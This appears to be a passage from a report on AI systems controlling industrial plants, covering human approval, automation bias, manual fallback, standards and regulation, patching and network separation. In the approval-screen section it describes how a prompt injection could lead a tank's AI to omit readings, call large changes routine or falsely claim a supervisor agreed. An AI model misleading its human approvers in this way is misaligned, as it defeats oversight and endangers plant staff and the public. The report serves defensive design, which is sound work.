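Suppose the tank's AI and similar systems send one operator 200 requests in an eight-hour shift. The most time the operator can give each request is

8 × 60 / 200 = 2.4 minutes.

That assumes the operator does nothing else. If other duties take half the shift, 1.2 minutes remain per request. The doctors in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. If a proper check takes 10 minutes because the operator has to read a separate gauge and phone the contractor, the operator can check only 48 requests in a whole shift.

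Researchers have not established how much time pressure affects automation bias. According to an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, time pressure is likely to worsen errors from automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but may have made its effects more severe. The study recorded few biased decisions, which may have hidden an effect of time pressure.

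Operators also find it hard to stay alert for rare attacks. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the operator receives a harmful request about once every five shifts, and could be right 99.9% of the time by approving everything unread.

A warning system could highlight suspicious requests, but it may also cause alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many false or unimportant alarms tend to stop responding to them. The Therac-25's operators had grown used to its stoppages in this way. If about one request in 1,000 is harmful, a system that catches every harmful request and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would give the operator about 50 false warnings for each real one.

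*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, found a similar effect with advice. Clinicians lost confidence in the system after a minority of poor responses and ignored many of its useful recommendations. A supervisor can therefore fail by trusting a system too much or by starting to ignore it.

Repeated attempts help an attacker against a human approver much as they do against an imperfect gate. However, an operator who refuses a strange request may become suspicious and investigate, which would make later attempts harder. Human supervision has this advantage only if the operator has time to investigate.

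### When the AI fills in the approval screen

Paying closer attention doesn't help an operator when the approval screen shows false information. If the level sensor falsely reports a half-full tank, the AI cites that reading in its request to open the valve, and the operator sees the same screen as when the tank really is half full. The proof by Taukoor and colleagues about filters applies equally to the operator.

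If an attacker controls the AI, the screen can mislead the operator even when the sensor is accurate. An injected note could lead the AI to omit a reading, describe a large change as routine, or claim that a supervisor has already agreed. The screen should therefore get its readings directly from the instruments, and ordinary code should generate the description of the command and its expected effect.

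The way a screen presents advice can also affect decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors followed a wrong diagnosis in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases when they received a language model's standard output. When the model gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, they followed its wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases.

Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work. A plant that requires a written explanation for every refusal but only one click for an approval would encourage operators to approve.

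A second source of information can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also received ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

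The trial tested both additions together, so the improvement may not be due to the ratings alone. At the tank, ratings from three models would not help against a false sensor reading if all three received that reading. A glass gauge on the side of the tank would be better, because the operator can read it without using the sensor, the network or any AI.

### Conditions for useful supervision

*From model failure to system harm* cites research on what a clinician needs, besides being present, to supervise an AI: the knowledge to judge its output, enough attention to spare, the authority to decide and an effective opportunity to intervene.

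Reducing the number of decisions is probably the easiest way to free up an operator's attention. A deterministic gate could refuse every command outside the permitted limits and allow routine changes well within them. If that left five unusual requests per eight-hour shift, the operator would have up to 96 minutes for each. Users can write some of these rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds who set rules about consequences such as spending money or deleting files. An agent's system then applied those rules to later actions. Requests that no rule settles can still go to the user.

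A person can intervene only with enough time to understand the situation. The federal guidelines for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond faster than Boeing's own test pilot did. Giving people a recommendation does not necessarily save time. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared forms of AI support for pilots and found that pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support throughout the flight, and tended to be slower. Continuous support also needs more work, because it was sensitive to disruptions when a normal flight became abnormal.

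A physical key or switch makes approval harder to fake, because neither software nor a remote attacker can turn it. Having to walk to a cabinet also interrupts the habit of clicking "approve". But a turned key usually permits every command that arrives, including those its holder doesn't know about. It also gives no protection when somebody forgets to turn it back, as happened in the Triton case. A key that springs back automatically or a switch that authorises a single command would help.

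Two-person approval can help with rare, serious decisions such as loading a new program into the PLC. If each approver misses 20% of harmful commands and their errors are independent, both will miss 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If both rely on the same screen and it shows false information, they may make the same mistakes, which would leave the combined rate at 20%. The second person might also approve because the first one did. It is better for one person to check the command on the screen while the other checks the equipment and reports the reading before learning the first person's decision.

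These arrangements can help a person catch unusual and persuasive requests that no rule anticipated. A person still does not meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, because nobody can test human judgment completely. Preventing the worst outcomes therefore requires a limit, such as the tank's interlock, that holds even after a person approves a request by mistake.

### Running the plant by hand

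If an attacker disables the AI and the central control system, the last fallback may be to run the equipment by hand. Ukrainian electricity staff did this in 2015 when they closed breakers at the substations. At the tank, an operator would read the glass gauge and turn the inlet valve by hand. This works only if the valve has a handwheel, the gauge works without the network, and someone on the shift knows how full the tank should be.

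The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, surveyed 696 practitioners for its *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, published on 10 November. Only 15% said their critical operations could fully sustain safe manual running for more than 48 hours without central control (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

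Plants outside the 15% would not necessarily fail, since some respondents who did not know may work at capable ones. The answers are also self-assessments, and many respondents may not operate equipment themselves. Respondents' four most common roles in the previous year's survey were all in security (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*).

Two days of manual running would not cover the downtime from many serious attacks. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports from the 2026 survey that 31% of ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock computers and demand payment, kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months.

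Staffing is one reason a plant might be able to run by hand for a few hours but not for days. Suppose one operator normally supervises 20 tanks from a screen, but an operator working by hand can look after only four. The plant then needs five operators on each eight-hour shift, or 15 a day instead of three. A plant that reduced its staff when it automated may not have that many.

Senior security leaders were more optimistic in a separate, smaller SANS survey. All respondents expected production to continue after a complete compromise of the company's ordinary IT. 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time, and 38% expected to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems. The question differed from the one practitioners were asked, because a plant can lose its office computers and keep its central control system. Only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing, according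 to Zorz.

Other SANS results are higher. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for running control systems at reduced capacity or manually during a cyber incident. In a SANS survey of water utilities, 61% of facilities had confirmed by testing that they could operate manually without their usual control workstations. Neither figure uses a 48-hour criterion, and the second covers only one industry, so comparing them with the lower result does not show that manual capability has since fallen sharply.

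### Practice and the loss of skill

Automation also takes away the practice that staff need for manual operation. An operator who adjusts the inlet valve every day learns how quickly the tank fills and how the valve behaves when it sticks. Once an AI makes those adjustments, the operator may touch the valve only when the AI has failed and the tank is probably already in an unusual state. New staff may never have operated the valve by hand. Lack of practice would also weaken human approval, since someone who no longer knows how the tank behaves is less able to recognise a bad command.

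The SANS surveys suggest that many plants depend on a few people's knowledge, though they did not measure this loss directly. In 2026, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk, and only 5% reported no such dependence. If those employees retire, the plant may still have written instructions but nobody who has carried them out.

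Regular drills are the obvious remedy, but they are uncommon. Hinton reports that 29% of organisations in the 2026 survey tested their resilience plans at least once a year, while 16% had never formally tested them. Among those that tested at least annually and had fully included their control systems in recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These recovery times are estimates, not measurements, and the difference may reflect better funding rather than testing and planning.

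Staff who would operate the equipment by hand should also take part in incident exercises. In the 2026 leadership survey, only 58% of these exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to attend. Christopher found in 2025 that organisations that considered themselves fully prepared were 66% more likely to include field technicians. Preparedness was again self-assessed, so this does not prove that including technicians improved preparedness.

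In a useful drill for the tank, engineers would switch off the AI and the operator's usual screen, and an ordinary night shift would run the tank using the glass gauge and handwheel. Engineers should leave the high-level protection active throughout, because tired people working by hand can overfill a tank too. If a plant's staff expect to keep it running this way for 48 hours, they need to practise at least one shift handover, in which the incoming operator takes over a half-full tank with no computer record of what the previous operator did.

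## Standards, law and official guidance

Standards, laws and official guidance on AI in critical equipment matter most for plants that would not otherwise install a gate, keep a handwheel on the inlet valve or drill the night shift. They mostly record what experts agree is sensible. Few rest on measurements of how often a safeguard stops an attack, so they are better evidence of professional opinion than of what works.

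### The nine-agency guidance on AI in plants

CISA, two other US agencies and one agency each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance in December 2025 on using AI in operational technology (OT). They advise plants to push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant network. They suggest one-way transfers and intermediate storage that keeps an audit record.

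That is easy to arrange for an AI that only gives advice, but the tank's AI also changes set points, which have to travel back to the plant. A server on the plant's side could collect the proposed set points every few minutes, so that nobody outside could open a connection into the plant. An injected instruction could still affect those set points, so the gate would have to check them as before.

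The agencies also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Where an AI updates control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, a second sensor or changes in the equipment's state to signal when a person should step in. Logs should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's.

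Operators should be able to switch AI features off, and the agencies want contracts to specify the conditions for doing so. The agencies also want plants to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. A vendor that discovers its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell its customers.

All of this is voluntary. The oil company BP and several firms that sell security products contributed to the guidance, and its worked example, an AI that predicts generator failures, is fictional. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards plants require. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment policy paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard it. They compare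 this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and warn that fixes will become harder and more expensive once AI is built in.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

The main security standards for industrial control systems are the ISA/IEC 62443 series. Under these standards, the owner first divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, connected by conduits, which are groups of communication channels. At the tank, the office network with the maintenance log could be one zone, the AI's server another, and the PLC and operator screen a third. The standards require the owner either to give safety equipment its own zone or to treat everything in its zone as safety equipment.

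The owner then gives each zone a target security level, which describes the attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or through casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial controls |
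| 4 | An attacker like the one at level 3, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

The standards distinguish this target from the level a product is capable of and the level the finished plant achieves. If the tank's zone has a target of 3 but its old PLC is only capable of 1, the owner has to make up the difference, for instance with a gate on the conduit. The requirements cover seven areas, including user identification, permissions and system integrity, and a zone can have a different level in each. From level 1 up, a system must be able to put its outputs in a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. At level 4, it must also support approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the process.

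Safety integrity levels correspond to failure probabilities, but security levels do not, so a plant cannot use Level 3 to estimate what share of skilled attackers will fail. The standards also deal better with the routes messages take than with what the messages mean. A conduit could authenticate the contractor and check the format of the maintenance note, but still deliver a prompt injection to the AI. Companies have to follow the series only where a contract or regulator requires it.

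### Zero trust and the planned NIST profile

A zero trust system does not grant access just because a request comes from inside the network, and its designers assume that an intruder is already there. In April 2026, five US government bodies adapted the idea for industrial plants in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. They warn against copying office security practices unchanged, because even a routine network scan can knock an old device offline.

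The guide recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC. The tank's AI could then write the two set points but not the command that opens the valve, so its account would allow only what the managers approved. Vendors should get access only for limited periods, and changes to control logic on critical systems should require a second proof of identity, which may be physical presence at the machine. CISA also considers emergency access non-negotiable, so plants need override accounts that expire quickly and are thoroughly logged.

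The International Society of Automation, which develops the 62443 series, had already mapped those standards to zero trust in August 2024, according to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*. The identity checks in either approach don't solve prompt injection, because the tank's AI would pass them all while carrying out the contractor's hidden instruction.

NIST plans a more specific document on AI in critical infrastructure, which still appears to be at an early stage. In an April concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) list needs such as deterministic behaviour, resistance to adversarial inputs and fail-safe operation, and plan to cover old equipment. One of their examples is an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks by itself. Such an agent could have considerable control authority, because disconnecting a network to stop an intruder can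 also cut operators off from their equipment. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including agents, for comment until 18 December. It would give engineers and regulators common names for attacks, but it sets no limits on what an AI may control.

NERC, the reliability organisation for the North American power grid, has binding security rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. These require grid companies to control access to important systems and to authorise and record changes to them, but the standards were not designed around AI.

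### Medical devices and vehicles

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to new FDA applications for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The FDA interprets this to include devices with Bluetooth, other radio links or USB ports. The maker must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. It must release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

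The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025 to cover section 524B, adds detail on control authority but does not bind manufacturers. It recommends that a device authenticate anyone who connects to it and refuse anything its designers have not expressly permitted. The maker of an implant would still have to work out how an ambulance crew could get access in an emergency. Makers also submit threat models and test results, which give the FDA evidence about each device in addition to the special controls that already cover insulin systems. Section 524B does not apply retroactively to devices such as the recalled MiniMed pumps.

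UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, sets cybersecurity rules for carmakers. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Before selling a model, the maker must show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks across the vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. It must also assess the risks to the model itself, test its protections and report at least once a year on the attacks it has monitored. An annex lists threats to consider, including false messages on the vehicle's internal network.

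The regulation does not specify which component may command the brakes. A maker can choose its own gateway or interlock if it convinces the authority that the risk is under control. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the older design did not comply. The US does not apply the regulation, but its road safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes voluntary cybersecurity practices and can order a recall when a flaw endangers safety.

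### Safety components under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, also count if the product needs a third-party assessment. Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, so the same AI could be subject to different requirements at a waterworks and a chemical plant, even if the chemical plant's tank is more dangerous.

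In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely to optimise performance, automate tasks or add convenience does not have a safety function. The amended definition, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, still covers a component whose failure endangers people or property.

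Suppose a waterworks buys the tank's AI as a tool for saving energy. The vendor can fairly say that the AI has no safety function. Whether its failure endangers anyone depends on the interlock and on what the plant's account lets the AI write, and the customer may change both after the sale. How the law classifies the AI therefore depends partly on facts the vendor does not control.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can override them or stop them in a safe state. It also requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments on human approval suggest that awareness alone is weak protection. Article 15 requires systems to be robust against errors and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, for example with inputs designed to cause a mistake. That wording seems broad enough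 to cover prompt injection.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the infrastructure category were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

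The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Until the rest appear, providers have little official guidance on how much robustness is enough.

For vehicles and machinery, AI requirements come through the rules for those products instead. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules, so carmakers would meet them through vehicle approval. AI in machinery will have to meet only machinery safety rules, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instructs the Commission to add AI requirements to those rules. The amendment confirms that makers may keep using harmonised standards in place of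 an outside assessor wherever their product's law allows it.

### The documents compared

| Document | Who must follow it | Main rule about authority | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency guidance on AI in OT | Nobody | Limit AI control without a person in the loop, and let operators switch AI off | Judgement of agencies and companies |
| IEC 62443 | Companies whose contracts or regulators require it | Divide the plant into zones and control what passes between them | Committee consensus |
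| Zero trust guide | Nobody | Check each access, but keep an emergency override | Judgement of agencies and past intrusions |
| NIST profile | Nobody | None yet | NIST is collecting it |
| NERC CIP | North American grid companies | Control access, and authorise and record changes | Industry consensus, with regulators' approval |
| Section 524B | Makers of new connected medical devices in the US | Keep devices secure and supply patches | Each maker's analysis and tests, which the FDA reviews |
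| UN Regulation 155 | Carmakers in countries that apply it | Control risks such as false commands | Each maker's analysis and tests, which an approval authority reviews |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Let people override or stop the AI, and make it resist manipulation | Each provider's documentation, sometimes with an outside assessment |

The rules that bind manufacturers also produce evidence about particular products. No comparable rules or evidence exist for how a plant connects a general-purpose AI to its own equipment, and most of the advice on such connections is voluntary. Utilities will describe these connections under New York's order, but the order sets no limits on them.

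### Updates that leave no record

Change control works only if someone notices the change. Under the standard CIP-010, grid companies keep a baseline for their important systems, which covers items such as firmware, installed software and its version, open network ports and security patches. They authorise and record changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline.

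Suppose the tank's AI runs on a vendor's servers. On Monday it responds to a note about a dirty heater by lowering the temperature 5 degrees. After an update on Tuesday, it responds to the same note by lowering the temperature 15 degrees. The plant's software, ports and patches are the same on both days, so the engineers have nothing to approve and an investigator would find no record of a change.

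Besides updates, Ampyx Cyber describes vendors that switch on new features in a product the utility approved two years earlier, and employees who connect an approved tool to new data. A better baseline would include the model's version, instructions, data sources, tools and permissions. The plant would also need a contract that requires the vendor to keep the model version fixed and to give notice before withdrawing it. After each change, engineers could run the AI in advisory mode and compare its proposals with the old version's before letting it write set points again.

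The gate helps here because its limits stay the same when the model changes, but it would not reveal that the AI had started making larger changes within those limits.

### Equipment that cannot check who is commanding it

Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. Plants keep equipment for decades, and many old controllers cannot check who sent a command. Some newer controllers can, but owners often leave the feature off so that the controllers work with older equipment.

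CISA generally prioritizes digital signatures over encryption in industrial plants. A signature proves who sent a command and that nobody altered it. Encryption keeps messages secret, but outsiders gain little from learning a reading such as a tank's temperature. Encryption can also delay urgent messages, and an encrypted link may stop working if a certificate expires. A plant can still read signed, unencrypted messages when that happens.

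CISA recommends placing a gateway in front of a controller that cannot check signatures. The gateway authenticates the sender and passes the command on in the old format. The wire between the gateway and the controller stays unprotected, so both should be in the same locked cabinet, and no other cable should lead in. A monitor can also detect commands that arrive too often, which may mean that a second device is posing as the legitimate sender.

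### Fast patches and slow certification

Security engineers want to install a patch before attackers use the flaw it fixes, but safety engineers want to know that the patch will not stop a shut-off valve from closing. Under the functional safety standards, safety engineers analyse the effects of each software change and retest the affected parts. CISA describes a similar process for plants in general, with engineering, safety and operational reviews and a full backup before and after the change. Many plants can install a patch only during a planned shutdown.

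Waiting has a cost that engineers can estimate. Suppose a flaw gives attackers a 1% chance each month of taking over the tank's safety controller, and certifying the patch takes six months. The chance of a takeover in that time is

1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%.

If installing the patch untested has a 2% chance of disabling the protection, and the two outcomes are equally bad, waiting is more dangerous. But if the plant isolates the controller and cuts the monthly chance to 0.1%, the risk of waiting falls to 0.6%, and testing first is safer. Real plants rarely have such figures, but the example shows why CISA recommends isolating a vulnerable system when a patch has to wait. CISA also wants faster patching for remote-access systems and devices at the edge of the network, because attackers reach them first.

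For the more important systems, US grid rules require companies to assess new security patches at least every 35 days. Companies then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk without it.

Regulators can shorten the wait by approving some changes in advance. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a plan for specified future changes to a device, including its AI. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the tests in the plan. For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects approved systems, and to make sure a failed wireless update leaves the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state.

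The AI Act may give providers a reason to put off substantial redesigns, even ones that would make a system harder to manipulate. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified a grace period for systems already on the market. In general, the high-risk duties apply to those systems only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. An ordinary security patch should not count as a significant change.

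A plant can avoid some of the conflict by running the AI and its gate on separate computers, as with runtime assurance in aircraft. The vendor can then update the model without reopening the safety case for the gate.

### The dispute over separation

Those who favour strict separation want no network path from outside to equipment that can injure people. Without a connection, there is nothing to patch, and attackers cannot use it to exploit undiscovered flaws. The Triton intruders could not have reached the safety controllers remotely if the plant had kept them on a network of their own. A data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, gives much the same protection while letting the plant send out readings.

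AI strengthens this case because, as Pendleton and colleagues point out, it depends on power, water and telecommunications while those services come to depend on it. If a grid company needs a distant data centre to restart the grid, and the data centre needs the grid, a long blackout could disable both.

Supporters of connected systems reply that supposedly isolated systems often aren't isolated, because staff carry files in on USB drives, contractors plug in laptops, and someone eventually adds a modem. The owners of the smaller Polish heating plant trusted a private network that turned out to be accessible to outsiders. CISA warns buyers against products that rely on isolation alone for security, because isolation can give a false sense of safety.

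Connections also have safety benefits. Security staff can detect an intrusion sooner, specialists can help with a fault at a remote site, and vendors can deliver patches quickly. The Jeep recall was slow partly because someone had to install the update in each car by hand. Isolating equipment abruptly during an attack can stop production or cause an accident, so CISA tells security teams to decide with operators what can be cut off and for how long.

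Treating outgoing data and incoming commands separately resolves much of the disagreement. Monitoring, maintenance forecasts and most AI advice need only outgoing data, which a data diode can carry. Remote control and updates need an inbound connection, and an attacker can try to exploit any such connection. The case for strict separation is therefore strongest for safety instrumented systems, which have to work when everything else has failed and rarely need instructions from outside.

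Ordinary controls are harder to decide about because a sewage utility like Maroochy's cannot send someone to each pumping station for every adjustment. But it can make each station able to run safely on its own, as CISA recommends for each zone, so operators can cut the connection during an attack without stopping the pumps.
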